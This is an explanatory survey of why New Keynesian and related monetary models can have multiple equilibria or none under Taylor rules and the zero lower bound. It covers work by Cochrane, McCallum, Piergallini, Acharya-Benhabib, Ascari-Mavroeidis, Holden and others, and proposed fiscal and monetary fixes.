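If the central bank's rule respects the zero lower bound, paths to a zero interest rate reappear in the economy with satiation. The bound therefore matters only in some models, depending on how people value money at interest rates far below the target. Analysis near the target cannot distinguish these models, because the target is locally unique in all of them.

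### Inflation that rises without limit

Removing the bound does not rule out the paths that start above the target. On the path that starts at 2.1%, inflation passes 300% by year 20. Cochrane objects to discarding such paths because nominal explosions differ from real ones.

The transversality condition restricts real wealth, so exploding inflation need not violate it. Suppose government debt is worth 100 units of goods at the start of a year, and the government uses 1.96 units of tax revenue to repay part of it. The remaining 98.04 earns a real return of 2%, so the debt is worth 100 units again a year later. If prices unexpectedly double, the debt is worth 50 units, the government collects 0.98, and the debt stays at 50. Under this tax rule, which Cochrane uses for his proof, real debt is constant however fast prices rise. The present value of a constant amount shrinks to zero as its date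 moves further into the future, so the transversality condition holds on every path.

Share prices follow a similar unstable equation, but economists have a good reason to rule out explosive paths for them. If a share's price exceeds the present value of its dividends and keeps growing, its owners accumulate real wealth without limit and would be better off selling some shares and consuming more. In Cochrane's model, nobody can gain this way when inflation explodes, because consumption and real wealth are the same as at the target. As Cochrane writes, "Transversality conditions can rule out real explosions but not nominal explosions." Requiring inflation to stay bounded is therefore an additional assumption, and a questionable one, since hyperinflations have happened.

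Woodford defends the usual choice differently, in a 2003 book that Cochrane quotes. He argues that people may find it easy to coordinate on the target because it is locally unique. He thinks the economy is unlikely to move to an exploding path, since people would first have to greatly change their expectations about the distant future. Cochrane replies that in an unstable system a small event can justify a large change in expectations, just as anyone who sees a waiter trip expects the plates to crash. He argues that people would have good reason to expect hyperinflation if they knew that their central bank would always raise rates by more than inflation and that the real rate never changed. He also thinks people could plausibly expect inflation to decline slowly from 1% to near zero. Even if Woodford is right that the other equilibria are unlikely, they still exist.

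McCallum (2008), in *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, replies to an earlier draft of Cochrane's article and accepts its central point. He checks whether the conclusion changes in a model where money lowers the cost of making purchases. Households in this model reduce their money holdings as inflation explodes, but only towards a positive limit. The transversality condition for money therefore also holds, and the exploding path remains an equilibrium.

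McCallum excludes these paths by requiring equilibria to be learnable. He argues that people do not know the economy's equations and must estimate them from past data, so an equilibrium is plausible only if their estimates converge to it. In the running example, exploding paths fail this test because people must believe that the gap between inflation and the target grows by a factor of exactly 1.5 each year. If they estimate 1.49 instead, their forecast is consistent with the Taylor rule and the Fisher relation, which require 1.5, only if the gap is zero. The slightest error in the estimate therefore rules out the path. At the target, an error of one point in expected inflation moves actual inflation by only two-thirds of a point, and the error shrinks as people revise their forecasts.

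This argument requires a stricter definition of equilibrium. Cochrane had already objected in the draft that learnability goes beyond the standard definition, and that economists whose model has many equilibria should look for a different model. McCallum concedes that one could describe his position as claiming that the standard definition is flawed. So they agree that correct forecasts and individual optimization do not by themselves rule out exploding inflation in this model.

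### Running out of capacity

Piergallini does rule it out without a stricter definition, in a model with sticky prices. In Cochrane's model the real interest rate never changes. With sticky prices, an active rule raises the real rate when inflation is above the target, and households respond to a higher real rate by postponing consumption. In Piergallini's model, output equals consumption and satisfies

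growth rate of output = [R(π) − π − r] / σ,

where σ measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption. If inflation rose forever, the real rate would rise forever and output would have to grow faster and faster. But people have only so many hours in which to work.

Suppose inflation is 10% in the running example. The rule sets a nominal rate of 16%, so the real rate is 6%, four points above the rate at which households discount the future. If σ is one, output must grow by 4% a year. An economy that can produce at most 20% more than it does now could sustain that growth for less than five years. As output approaches the limit, extra work becomes so unpleasant that production costs rise steeply, and inflation must then fall to satisfy the equation for firms' prices. The path spirals outward around the target until inflation drops below the low-inflation steady state. There the nominal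 rate is already close to zero, so deeper deflation raises the real rate without limit. Implied output reaches capacity in finite time, and after that no path satisfies the equations.

This proof excludes a path of exploding inflation because the economy cannot produce the goods that the path would require. It does not use the transversality condition, which Piergallini notes would hold on such a path because the rising real rate drives the present value of future debt to zero. The paths to the low-inflation steady state do not require goods beyond what the economy can produce, so the proof does not exclude them.

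The proof depends on prices remaining sticky however high inflation becomes, which is doubtful in a hyperinflation, when firms have strong reason to change prices constantly. If prices became flexible, the real rate would no longer have to rise, and Cochrane's argument would apply again. Piergallini also assumes a cashless economy, a disutility of work that rises enough to keep people from ever using all their time, and a particular cost of changing prices. It is an open question whether the result holds when only some firms can change their prices at any one time.

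### Several bounded paths without a lower bound

Multiplicity can also take the form of moderate fluctuations around the target, much closer to normal conditions than exploding inflation or interest rates near zero. The models so far have a single representative household, so they leave out the risk of losing a job while others keep theirs. *Self-fulfilling fluctuations in HANK economies* (Acharya and Benhabib, 2024) adds this kind of risk using a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, a sticky-price model in which households differ in income and wealth. An October 2025 revision shows that if income risk rises in recessions, several bounded equilibria exist however strongly the central bank responds to inflation.

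If people expect a recession, they expect a greater risk of losing income, so they save more as a precaution. Their lower spending reduces output and inflation, causing the recession they expected. Under the Taylor rule, the central bank cuts the interest rate as inflation falls, but the cut may be too small to offset the extra saving.

Acharya and Benhabib describe this with a natural rate, the real interest rate that would keep output constant at its current level. It is

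natural rate = ρ − σ × y^(−Θ),

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, σ now measures the income risk they face at normal output, y is output relative to normal, and Θ measures how strongly risk rises when output falls. Without a link between risk and output, Θ is zero and the natural rate is constant. With a positive Θ, it falls in recessions, and it falls faster the deeper they are.

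A second steady state arises where the rule produces this lower real rate. Near the target, a strong response to inflation makes the real rate fall faster than the natural rate as output declines. But the pricing equation limits how far inflation can fall in a steady state, and therefore how far the rule lowers the real rate. The natural rate has no such limit, so the two rates are equal again at some lower level of output. A stronger response only moves this point to a deeper recession. A lower bound on interest rates creates a similar crossing, but Acharya and Benhabib deliberately leave out any such bound.

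The other equilibrium paths depend on how strongly risk varies with output:

- When it varies mildly, the target is locally unique if the central bank responds strongly enough to inflation, but a path leads from its neighbourhood to the second steady state.
- With a moderate link, the target is still locally unique, but the paths that leave its neighbourhood settle into a stable cycle around it.
- Above a further threshold, the target is not even locally unique, whatever the response to inflation.

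Acharya and Benhabib place the economy in the moderate range, using published estimates for the United States and a response of 1.5. Their preferred value of Θ is 28.1, so a 1% fall in output raises the rate at which people lose their higher income by about a third. Output in the second steady state is about 6.5% lower than at the target. By the model's equations, the natural rate there is about 2.5% instead of 4%, and prices fall by about 3% a year. On the cycle, output varies by about 2.5% on either side of normal, much as it does in an ordinary business cycle. The depth of the depressed steady state and the size of the cycle depend on how risk behaves away from normal output, which economists have only begun to measure.

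In one experiment, the central bank follows the Taylor rule as long as output is no more than 5% below normal. If output falls further, the bank switches permanently to keeping inflation exactly on target. This eliminates the second steady state, but the cycle remains because output on the cycle never falls far enough to trigger the switch. The model then has only one steady state, which is locally unique, but still has infinitely many bounded equilibrium paths.

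Rules that also respond to output, or that change the interest rate gradually, do not restore uniqueness either. Acharya and Benhabib prove that a rule restores uniqueness if it satisfies the Taylor principle and also moves the interest rate at least one for one with the natural rate. When people become pessimistic, the central bank then cuts the rate enough to remove their reason to spend less, so the pessimism cannot come true. In practice, the bank would have to know how the natural rate behaves in recessions that its own policy prevents. The proof also assumes that only bounded paths are equilibria and that interest rates can go as low as the rule requires. Their alternative is to combine a passive interest-rate rule with a fiscal policy that does not raise taxes enough to stabilize public debt.

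### Volatility that people create by expecting it

This kind of multiplicity can arise without differences between households. Khorrami and Mendo (2024), in *Fear, Indeterminacy, and Policy Responses*, return to an economy with a single representative household and no shocks to tastes or technology. They allow people to coordinate on a sunspot, a random event that matters only because everyone reacts to it. If people expect output to be volatile, they react to the sunspot in a way that makes output volatile.

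Expected volatility affects saving. In their model,

expected growth of the output gap = nominal rate − inflation − discount rate + ½ × variance,

where the output gap is the percentage difference between output and its normal level, and the variance refers to its unpredictable changes. Linear approximations drop the last term, which reflects the compensation people require for risk. Without it, an aggressive rule eliminates recession paths in the usual way. The central bank cuts the rate when output is low, the lower rate reduces expected growth, and output diverges. With it, fear of volatility makes people save more and so raises expected growth. Enough volatility offsets the rate cut and keeps output from collapsing. The recession can then continue without violating any condition of the model.

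Khorrami and Mendo prove that no conventional Taylor rule, however aggressive, eliminates these equilibria, because people can always coordinate on more volatility. Their main proofs assume that prices never change, though they also construct an example in which prices adjust. The equilibria occur only in recessions, because in a boom the extra growth would push output further from normal instead of back towards it.

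The volatility required can be large. In their simplest construction with a lower bound, the variance must exceed twice the difference between the discount rate and the bound. With a discount rate of 2% and a bound of zero, the standard deviation of output changes must exceed 20% a year, far more than rich countries normally experience. The result is more convincing as a warning about linear approximations than as an account of actual recessions. Lee and Dordal i Carreras (2025), in *Self-fulfilling Volatility and a New Monetary Policy*, also find self-fulfilling volatility in models with sticky prices, but there it can produce booms with unusually low risk as well as crises.

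Both papers propose that the central bank respond to risk. In Khorrami and Mendo's version, the bank responds strongly to output and also cuts the interest rate in recessions by at least as much as the compensation for risk rises. Fear then no longer stabilizes the recession, and the target is the only equilibrium in which volatility stays within certain limits. But any lower bound on the interest rate, however negative, brings the volatile equilibria back. Khorrami and Mendo therefore favour fiscal policy, with budget surpluses that do not adjust to keep public debt sustainable on every path.

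## Temporary shocks and sunspots that give two solutions or none

Most of the unwanted paths described so far never return to the target. An economist could dismiss them by assuming that everyone is certain inflation will return to the target. *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to dynamic models with occasionally binding constraints* (Holden, 2022) cites evidence that people do expect this when the central bank has an inflation target. Even under this assumption, a lower bound can leave more than one equilibrium path, or none.

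### A slump of uncertain length

Most work on this question uses the three-equation New Keynesian model, a basic sticky-price model. In percent per quarter, with an inflation target of zero and a normal real rate of 1%, the equations are

output gap = expected output gap − σ × (nominal rate − expected inflation − 1 + d)

inflation = β × expected inflation + λ × output gap

nominal rate = the larger of 0 and 1 + ψ × inflation.

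The first equation describes households' saving and the second describes firms' price-setting, as in the earlier sticky-price models. The third is the Taylor rule with its bound. The shock d makes households want to save more, as if the real rate were d points higher.

The shock starts at some value of d. Each quarter it continues with probability p. Otherwise it ends permanently and the economy returns to the target. Because the economy inherits nothing from the past, economists usually look for a solution in which output and inflation stay constant while the shock lasts. Expected inflation is then p times current inflation, since inflation is zero once the shock ends, and the expected output gap is likewise p times the current gap.

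The examples below use β = 0.99, σ = 1, λ = 0.4479 and a response to inflation of ψ = 1.5. *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment* (Ascari and Mavroeidis, 2021) takes the first three values from *Fiscal Policy in an Expectations-Driven Liquidity Trap* (Mertens and Ravn, 2014).

### Where supply and demand cross

With these expectations, the equations reduce to two curves on a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis and the output gap on the vertical axis. The firms' equation gives a supply curve, an upward-sloping straight line through the origin. The households' equation and the central bank's rule together give a tent-shaped demand curve.

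The tent peaks at −0.67% inflation, where the rate set by the rule reaches zero. To the right of the peak, the rule is active, so higher inflation means lower demand. To the left, the rate stays at zero, so each further fall in inflation raises the real rate and reduces demand. A larger shock moves the whole tent down.

The number of crossings depends on whether the left side of the tent is steeper than the supply curve. The two slopes are equal when

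(1 − p) × (1 − βp) = p × σ × λ.

With the values above, the threshold is p = 0.52, which corresponds to a shock that people expect to last about two quarters. Below the threshold, the supply curve is steeper and crosses the tent exactly once. Above the threshold, the supply curve crosses the tent twice if it passes below the peak and misses the tent if it passes above.

| p | Shock d | Inflation with a positive rate (%) | Inflation with a zero rate (%) | Number of solutions |
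|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.26 | none | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | none | −1.22 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −2.02 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −1.01 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | none | none | 0 |

The third row has a sunspot but no demand shock. People become pessimistic, and each quarter there is a 70% chance that the pessimism continues. Inflation falls to −2.02% a quarter and output to 1.39% below normal. People expect inflation of −1.42% next quarter, which is 70% of −2.02%. With the nominal rate at zero, the real rate is therefore 1.42%, 0.42 points above normal. People also expect output to be 0.97% below normal. The 0.42 and 0.97 add up to the 1.39% shortfall, so the pessimism is self-consistent. This is the liquidity trap that Mertens and Ravn attribute to a self-fulfilling state of low confidence.

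The pessimistic solution is a temporary version of the low-inflation steady state, where inflation in this example is −1% a quarter. The slump is deeper than in that steady state because people know it may end next quarter. That prospect raises expected inflation and output, so current conditions must be worse for the interest rate to stay at zero.

In this solution, the usual effects of policy can reverse. Deflation is milder with a shock of 0.5 (−1.01%) than with no shock (−2.02%), because moving the tent down shifts its left crossing to the right. Mertens and Ravn similarly find that higher government spending is deflationary in such a trap, contrary to the usual advice for a trap caused by a real shock. So it matters which solution an economy is in, and researchers have studied this question for Japan.

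In the last row, both candidate solutions fail. If the central bank sets a positive rate, the equations give inflation of −0.80%, at which the rule prescribes a negative rate. If the rate is zero, they give inflation of −0.40%, at which the rule prescribes a positive rate. At p = 0.7, no constant solution exists for any shock larger than 0.67.

### Why existence needs its own proof

Ascari and Mavroeidis call a model incoherent if it has no solution for some values of its shocks, and incomplete if it has more than one. A coherent and complete model has exactly one solution for every value of the shocks.

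They prove that the three-equation model with a bound is not coherent in general if the central bank follows the Taylor principle. Assuming that shocks are never too large restores existence, but the model is then incomplete. A passive rule can make the model coherent and complete, but only without local determinacy. Murakami, Shchapov and Zhang (2025), in *Global Determinacy according to HANK*, point out the same conflict. They call a model globally determinate if it is locally determinate and has only one solution that depends on the fewest possible variables. Such a model may still have more than one equilibrium path, because the definition leaves out paths that depend on anything else, such as how long a shock has lasted.

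In models without a bound, existence and uniqueness are nearly the same question, because two straight lines cross exactly once unless they are parallel. With a kink, the two have to be checked separately, and a proof that there is at most one solution does not show that one exists. In the example, the steep left side of the tent produces two solutions for small shocks and none for large ones, so checking only small shocks would not reveal that a solution can fail to exist.

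If a shock can take k values, Ascari and Mavroeidis find up to 2^k solutions, because the interest rate may be zero or positive at each value. They compute all eight for a flexible-price model whose shock takes three values. The model above has four solutions when p is 0.7 and the shock is 0.1, if people may expect the economy to end up at either the target or the low-inflation steady state. Inflation during the shock can be −0.10% or −1.82% if they expect the target, and −0.60% or −0.80% if they expect the low-inflation steady state.

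When there are several shocks, limiting their size also makes the largest value that one can take depend on the others and sometimes on past shocks. Ascari and Mavroeidis show that these limits are incompatible with the usual assumption that shocks to, say, monetary policy and household demand are independent.

Their result for the sticky-price model concerns only solutions that stay constant while the shock lasts. It leaves open whether inflation could follow a path that changes from quarter to quarter. For their flexible-price model, they rule out all bounded solutions when the shock is too large, including those that depend on the shock's history.

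### A shock that must end by a fixed date

In *A Step Towards a Solution to the Confidence-Driven Liquidity Trap Morass*, Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026) change one assumption by capping the shock's duration at a fixed number of quarters. The shock still ends at random within that limit. They prove that the three-equation model then has exactly one equilibrium path back to the target, whatever the shock's size or persistence.

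The proof starts with the last quarter in which the shock can be present. In that quarter, people know that output and inflation will be at target next quarter, so their expectations do not depend on current conditions. The left side of the tent-shaped demand curve becomes horizontal, because lower inflation today no longer lowers expected inflation and so no longer raises the real rate. The supply curve slopes upward, and the demand curve is flat and then falls, so they cross exactly once.

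One quarter earlier, people expect, with probability p, the values just found, and otherwise the target. These expectations are also fixed numbers, so the curves again cross once. Repeating this step back to the first quarter gives the whole path.

The same reasoning rules out pure pessimism. Suppose there is no shock to demand, and everyone knows that pessimism can last at most four quarters. If the interest rate were zero in the fourth quarter, the real rate would also be zero, one point below normal. Output would be 1% above normal and inflation 0.45%, so the rule would set a rate of 1.67% instead of zero. The economy must therefore be at the target in the fourth quarter. People know this in the third quarter, so the economy must be at the target then too, and the same argument applies to the second and first quarters.

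The argument works however distant the last date is. With p at 0.7 and no last date, the chance that pessimism lasts longer than ten years is less than one in a million. Ruling out that possibility still removes the pessimistic solution entirely, because at every date the solution relies on a chance that pessimism continues.

The next table applies the recursion with p = 0.7 to two of the shocks from the previous table. Each row shows the first quarter of a shock with a given maximum length.

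| Maximum length (quarters) | Inflation, shock of 0.5 (%) | Inflation, shock of 0.8 (%) | Nominal rate, shock of 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.21 | 0.68 |
| 2 | −0.27 | −0.43 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.59 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −0.43 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.50 | −1.49 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.50 | −3.96 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.50 | −38.8 | 0 |

With a shock of 0.5, inflation approaches −0.50%, the solution with a positive interest rate. The other solution, −1.01%, also satisfies the recursion, because inflation is −1.01% this quarter when people expect it to be −1.01% next quarter if the shock continues. But no path that ends at the target reaches that value.

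With a shock of 0.8, which had no constant solution, a path exists for every maximum length of the shock, but the path depends heavily on that length. If the shock can last 20 quarters, prices fall by 39% in the first quarter and output is 42% below normal. These figures are absurd, and the linear equations are not reliable so far from the target. At the bound, each additional quarter eventually multiplies the effect by about 1.92 × p, or 1.35 here. The distant end date hardly affects the present if this factor is below one, which requires p to be below 0.52, the same threshold as before. With a higher p, what people believe about an unlikely and distant quarter can dominate what happens today.

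Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup acknowledge that such unbounded effects are a puzzle, and suggest that when p is above the threshold, only a fairly short maximum length gives reasonable results. The threshold in their calibration is 0.75, which corresponds to an expected length of one year. They also find that government spending raises private consumption at the bound however persistent the shock, provided the bound lasts long enough, so the reversal in the pessimistic solution disappears. They limit their claims to a one-off shock in the standard model, and their proof does not cover sunspots that can recur.

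### What the end point decides

The proof needs an end point, which need not be the target. Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup also prove uniqueness when the economy goes to the low-inflation steady state after the shock. Suppose d is 0.5 and the shock is in its last possible quarter. If people expect to be at the target next quarter, inflation is −0.13% and the interest rate is positive. If they expect to be at the low-inflation steady state, inflation is −1.22% and the rate is zero. Each end point gives one path, so the model has at least two paths, and the recursion does not determine which one occurs.

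The assumption about the end point is also restrictive, since it requires the economy to be exactly at the chosen steady state once the shock is over. For the low-inflation steady state, this excludes many other paths, because the economy could also approach it gradually from any point on its stable arm.

Cai, Roulleau-Pasdeloup and Zheng (2025), in *Endogenous Persistence at the Effective Lower Bound*, vary the end point in another way, by changing how the central bank sets rates after it leaves the bound. If it returns to the Taylor rule at once, the effects of policy at the bound can grow without limit when persistence is above the threshold. If it instead follows a path of rates that they construct, the effects stay finite and match those in Mertens and Ravn's pessimistic solution. People in this version foresee everything, so there is no sunspot. The earlier path is unique once the modeller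 chooses what happens after the bound, but different choices give opposite policy advice.

### Two paths that both return to the target

In the three-equation model, fixing a return to the target is enough for uniqueness because the economy inherits nothing from the past. Holden shows that this can fail once it does inherit something. One of his examples has flexible prices, an inflation target of zero and a central bank that also responds to last year's inflation. With a real rate of 2% and one of the values he allows for that response, the rule is

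nominal rate = the larger of 0 and 2 + 2 × inflation − 0.75 × last year's inflation.

Without the bound, the target is locally determinate. With it, two paths start from zero inflation in year 0, although no shock occurs.

| Year | Inflation, first path (%) | Nominal rate, first path (%) | Inflation, second path (%) | Nominal rate, second path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
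| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.75 |

On the second path, the Fisher relation holds every year and inflation returns to the target. The rule prescribes an interest rate of −6% in year 1, so the bound keeps the rate six points above the rule. People face the same conditions as if the central bank had announced an extra six points on top of its rule. In the model without a bound, each extra point lowers inflation so much that the interest rate ends up a third of a point lower. Six extra points reduce it from 2% to exactly zero, so the fall to the bound is self-consistent.

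Holden's general condition rules out this kind of reversal. His method applies to models that are linear apart from the bound, in which people foresee the whole path. He removes the bound and calculates how the interest rate at each date responds to an announcement that the central bank will set the rate one point above its rule at a given present or future date. These responses form a matrix M, with one column for each date of the announced increase. There is exactly one path back to the target for every sequence of current and anticipated shocks if and only if M is a P-matrix. M is a P-matrix if, for every set of dates, the rows and columns for those dates form a matrix with a positive determinant.

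For a single date, the condition requires that an announced increase raise the interest rate when it takes effect. In the example, the response in year 1 is −1/3, so the condition fails. For two dates, the product of each rate's response to the increase at its own date must also exceed the product of each rate's response to the increase at the other date. The condition covers only paths that leave the bound by some chosen date, but that date can be hundreds of years away.

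The three-equation model satisfies the condition. With the values used above, an extra point raises the current interest rate by 0.60 points and has no effect in later periods, so the relevant determinants are all powers of 0.60. This agrees with Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup, who also work backwards from an end point but require people to know only the latest possible date, not the actual one. However, over 40 quarters the determinant is only about one billionth, and Holden proves that over a long enough horizon, an arbitrarily small change to a single entry of M can make it negative. He therefore considers the uniqueness fragile. A positive inflation target is enough to eliminate it, because differences between firms' prices then carry over from one period to the next.

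Larger models tend to fail the P-matrix condition. Holden adds a zero lower bound on the interest rate to the Smets–Wouters model, a widely used model of the US economy, and finds that M is not a P-matrix once the horizon reaches nine quarters. He computes two paths that follow the same set of shocks and both return to the target. On one, output and consumption expand after an initial dip. On the other, the interest rate stays at zero for much longer, and output, consumption and inflation all fall. After some other shocks, no path returns to the target. An interest-rate rule that responds to the price level can avoid both problems.

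A model with several paths under perfect foresight usually has infinitely many when people are uncertain. Holden shows that the economy can then switch randomly between the neighbourhoods of those paths, with everyone knowing the probabilities. These visits to the bound can be as short as one period, whereas the pessimism in Mertens and Ravn must be persistent enough to sustain itself.

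## Policies meant to rule out the unwanted paths

Economists have looked for a monetary policy promise that would give people no reason to expect a slide to low inflation, much as deposit insurance gives depositors no reason to run on a bank. For such a promise to work, the unwanted path must violate some condition of equilibrium, and people must believe that the government or central bank would keep the promise.

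### Debt that grows too fast in the trap

Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2002), in *Avoiding Liquidity Traps*, keep the Taylor rule but give up Ricardian fiscal policy. The government promises to cut taxes so much as inflation falls that its debt would become unsustainable in a liquidity trap.

Their draft of January 2000 includes a simple version of this policy. The government fixes the growth rate of its total liabilities (money plus bonds) between the nominal interest rate in the trap and the one at the target. In the running example, these rates are 0% and 4%, so the government could choose growth of 3% a year. At the target, the liabilities are discounted at 4%, so their present value shrinks toward zero by about 1% a year, as the transversality condition requires. In the trap, the discount rate is 0%, so their present value grows by 3% a year, which violates the condition. The trap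 is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is any path that leads to it.

A balanced budget can also rule out the trap, but only if the interest rate in the trap is zero. With a balanced budget, the government collects just enough tax to pay the interest on its bonds, so its total liabilities stay constant in money terms. At a zero interest rate, falling prices raise the real value of these liabilities by 2% a year, which equals the real interest rate. Their present value therefore never shrinks, and the trap violates the transversality condition. If the rate is positive, such as the 2.5% in the calibrated model described earlier, the present value shrinks by that percentage each year and the trap remains an equilibrium.

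Another popular proposal is to print money. Benhabib and colleagues consider a central bank that switches from its interest-rate rule to constant money growth when the economy nears the trap. Under Ricardian fiscal policy, the switch doesn't work and can make the deflation worse, because a path on which the purchasing power of money grows without limit still satisfies every equilibrium condition. The switch does work if the government also limits its debt, for instance by issuing none, and the central bank never shrinks the money supply. The present value of the money then does not fall to zero as the interest rate approaches zero, so households would want to spend it. The version that keeps the Taylor rule near the target also requires a positive inflation target.

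### Stopping a deflation or making it impossible

Cochrane objects that proposals of this kind confuse ending a deflation with ruling it out as an equilibrium. If a government ends a deflation with a policy that lets markets clear at every date, the path that includes both the deflation and its end is still an equilibrium. To exclude that path, the government must commit to a policy under which no equilibrium can form at some point along it, which Cochrane describes as a threat to "blow up the economy".

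In the fiscal proposal, the central bank still follows the Taylor rule in the trap, which keeps inflation low, while the government runs deficits consistent only with higher inflation. Cochrane asks why people would expect this when the government could coordinate monetary and fiscal policy and end the deflation. A threat can change an opponent's behaviour in a game, but none of the millions of households in the private sector can affect the outcome by giving in. He adds that a commitment to negative interest rates would rule out the trap just as well and more openly.

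Cochrane is more sympathetic to another reading of the same proposal. Every path that starts below the target leads to exploding government debt, so households have too much wealth from the first day. They try to spend it, which pushes inflation back up at once. On this reading, the promise is feasible and works through ordinary demand, but people must believe that the government would let its debt explode. He points out that the United States later combined near-zero interest rates with $1.5 trillion deficits. This resembles the proposed policy but does not support the theory, because if people had expected the policy, inflation should never have fallen.

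Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, defend a related policy. The central bank follows the Taylor rule while inflation stays within a certain range and switches to constant money growth if inflation ever leaves it. Christiano and Takahashi agree with Cochrane that the bank could not carry out this threat in his model. If inflation is too high, the Taylor rule requires a high interest rate this period, and slow money growth guarantees low inflation next period. The real interest rate would have to rise, but it cannot when output is fixed.

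In their own model, output can fall, and firms set prices before they know what other firms will charge. Suppose a firm thinks that the others will raise prices by one point more than the target rate. If the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, the firm expects a rise of 1.5 points. It also expects inflation to return to the target next period, because the escape clause leaves no other equilibrium, so the real interest rate is 1.5 points above normal. For illustration, suppose that each extra point reduces consumption by 0.5%, and that each 1% fall in consumption reduces real wages by 3%. Real wages then fall by 2.25%. Since other prices are 1% higher, the firm's costs end up 1.25% below the level that goes with target inflation, and it sets its price 1.25% below that level too. Every other firm reasons the same way, so none of them raises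 its price by the extra point. The policy relies only on the threat of a recession, which the central bank is able to cause.

This answers the impossibility objection for high inflation, but the argument that the policy rules out the trap is weaker. The range excludes any inflation rate at which the lower bound binds, so the bank abandons its rule before the interest rate reaches zero. The model also has no government debt, and money growth after the switch is never negative. Benhabib and colleagues had already found that a switch to money growth works under these conditions. Christiano and Takahashi acknowledge that non-negative money growth may not exclude a zero interest rate if the government has debt.

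### Budget surpluses that ignore the debt

Piergallini looks for a combination of policies that never has to change. The sticky-price model is the one described earlier, which also includes public debt. Prices cannot jump, so the economy inherits the real value of the debt, while inflation and output are jump variables. The central bank's rule is passive at every inflation rate, which leaves the target as the only steady state. The government's budget surplus before interest payments is

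surplus = *s* + α × debt,

where *s* is a part that the government sets independently and α is the response to debt. Debt therefore changes according to

change in debt = (real rate − α) × debt − *s*.

If α is smaller than the normal real rate, the surplus does not respond strongly enough to stabilize the debt. The model then has one stable root and one inherited variable, so the path is unique by the usual count. On this path, when debt is too high, inflation jumps above the target. Under the passive rule, the real interest rate then falls, and debt shrinks back to its steady state.

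Piergallini then checks the transversality condition directly. Let *q* be the present value of the debt. A higher real interest rate makes the debt grow faster, but it also means that future debt counts for less today. The two effects cancel exactly, so the real rate drops out of the first term:

change in *q* = −α × *q* − discounted value of *s*.

On any path where inflation returns to the target, the last term goes to zero. For any positive α, *q* then goes to zero too, even if the debt itself grows forever. The transversality condition therefore holds on all of these paths and cannot be used to select one of them.

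The table illustrates this with a real rate of 2% and a steady-state debt of 100 units. The government starts with a debt of 110, and inflation stays at the target throughout. In the first case α is 1%, and in the second it is zero.

| Year | Debt, α = 1% | Present value, α = 1% | Debt, α = 0 | Present value, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 127 | 17.2 | 174 | 23.5 |
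| 200 | 174 | 3.2 | 646 | 11.8 |
| 300 | 301 | 0.7 | 4,134 | 10.2 |

With α at 1%, the path in the table and the path selected by the root count, which has a burst of inflation, are both equilibria. Other initial inflation rates give further equilibria. With α at zero, the present value of the debt approaches 10 instead of zero, because the initial debt is 110 and the present value of all future surpluses is 100. Households would want to spend the difference, so inflation cannot stay at the target.

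Inflation must instead start above the target. Under a passive rule, higher inflation lowers real interest rates, which raises the present value of the surpluses. This present value rises with the starting value of inflation, so only one starting value can match the initial debt. Piergallini shows that the remaining paths fail for other reasons. On a path of exploding inflation, the real rate falls so far that the present value of future surpluses becomes infinite, and households could pay their taxes only by borrowing forever. A path of endless deflation runs into the limit on output described earlier.

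This proves that there is at most one equilibrium, but there may be none if the initial debt is too large. In Piergallini's numerical example, the limit is about one and a half times the steady-state debt.

The policy requires no threat, but people must believe that surpluses will always be positive and will never respond to the debt. Even a response of 0.01% would restore the extra paths. Some of these paths are implausible because debt and taxes grow without limit while output does not, although households in the model can always pay the taxes out of the interest they receive. A ceiling on tax revenue would exclude the paths on which debt grows forever, because surpluses would eventually stop responding to the debt. Piergallini notes that Cochrane reaches a similar result by requiring the ratio of debt to output to stabilise, and classifies this requirement as an extra assumption that households'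 optimal behaviour does not imply.

### Promises about what happens at the bound

*The Spender of Last Resort* (Lee and Nomura, 2026) uses government purchases instead of debt. Whenever the Taylor rule would prescribe a negative interest rate, the government buys enough goods to raise output and inflation until the rule prescribes zero. It pays for the purchases with taxes in the same quarter. The policy therefore rules out the unwanted trap, in which the rule prescribes a negative rate forever.

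The model's calibration to the United States puts the interest rate at the bound about 5% of the time. The extra purchases average 2.65% of output when they are needed and 0.14% over the whole simulation. Inflation stays fairly stable at the bound, but the share of people without work varies more than twice as much as it would in the same periods if the central bank could set negative rates.

Lee and Nomura's uniqueness result applies only to equilibria in which outcomes remain bounded and depend solely on last quarter's interest rate and the current shocks. This leaves out paths that depend on sunspots or on a longer history. They also exclude equilibria with trap behaviour and assume that a feasible amount of spending can always raise the prescribed rate to zero. Their formal proposition is that the interest rate has a unique long-run distribution, which is weaker than the claim that the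 economy has only one equilibrium path.

Duarte (2016), in *How to Escape a Liquidity Trap with Interest Rate Rules*, keeps fiscal policy Ricardian and relies on the central bank alone. In this sticky-price model, a temporary fall in the normal real rate pushes the interest rate to zero. The central bank promises to keep it there for some time, and the date when it raises the rate, called liftoff, depends on how the economy behaves. If people expect deflation or a deeper slump, the bank postpones liftoff.

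The bank also must not follow the Taylor principle after liftoff. For example, it can follow a fixed path of interest rates that returns to normal. The economy then cannot settle in the trap, because the trap requires a rate near zero. A fixed path would usually allow many starting values for inflation and output, as in the first section, but here each pair of starting values has its own liftoff date. Duarte derives a minimum delay for each pair so that only the intended pair belongs to an equilibrium. Longer delays also work, so the bank does not need to know the exact minimum.

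If the bank fixes the liftoff date in advance, it can achieve either the best outcome or global uniqueness, but in general not both. The Federal Reserve announced such a date in August 2011, when it said rates would stay near zero at least until mid-2013. In 2012, it replaced the date with conditions on unemployment and forecast inflation. Duarte considers this a large improvement but still insufficient, because liftoff must also depend on the past. The Fed could have added, for instance, that it would wait until average inflation over the previous year exceeded 1.5%.

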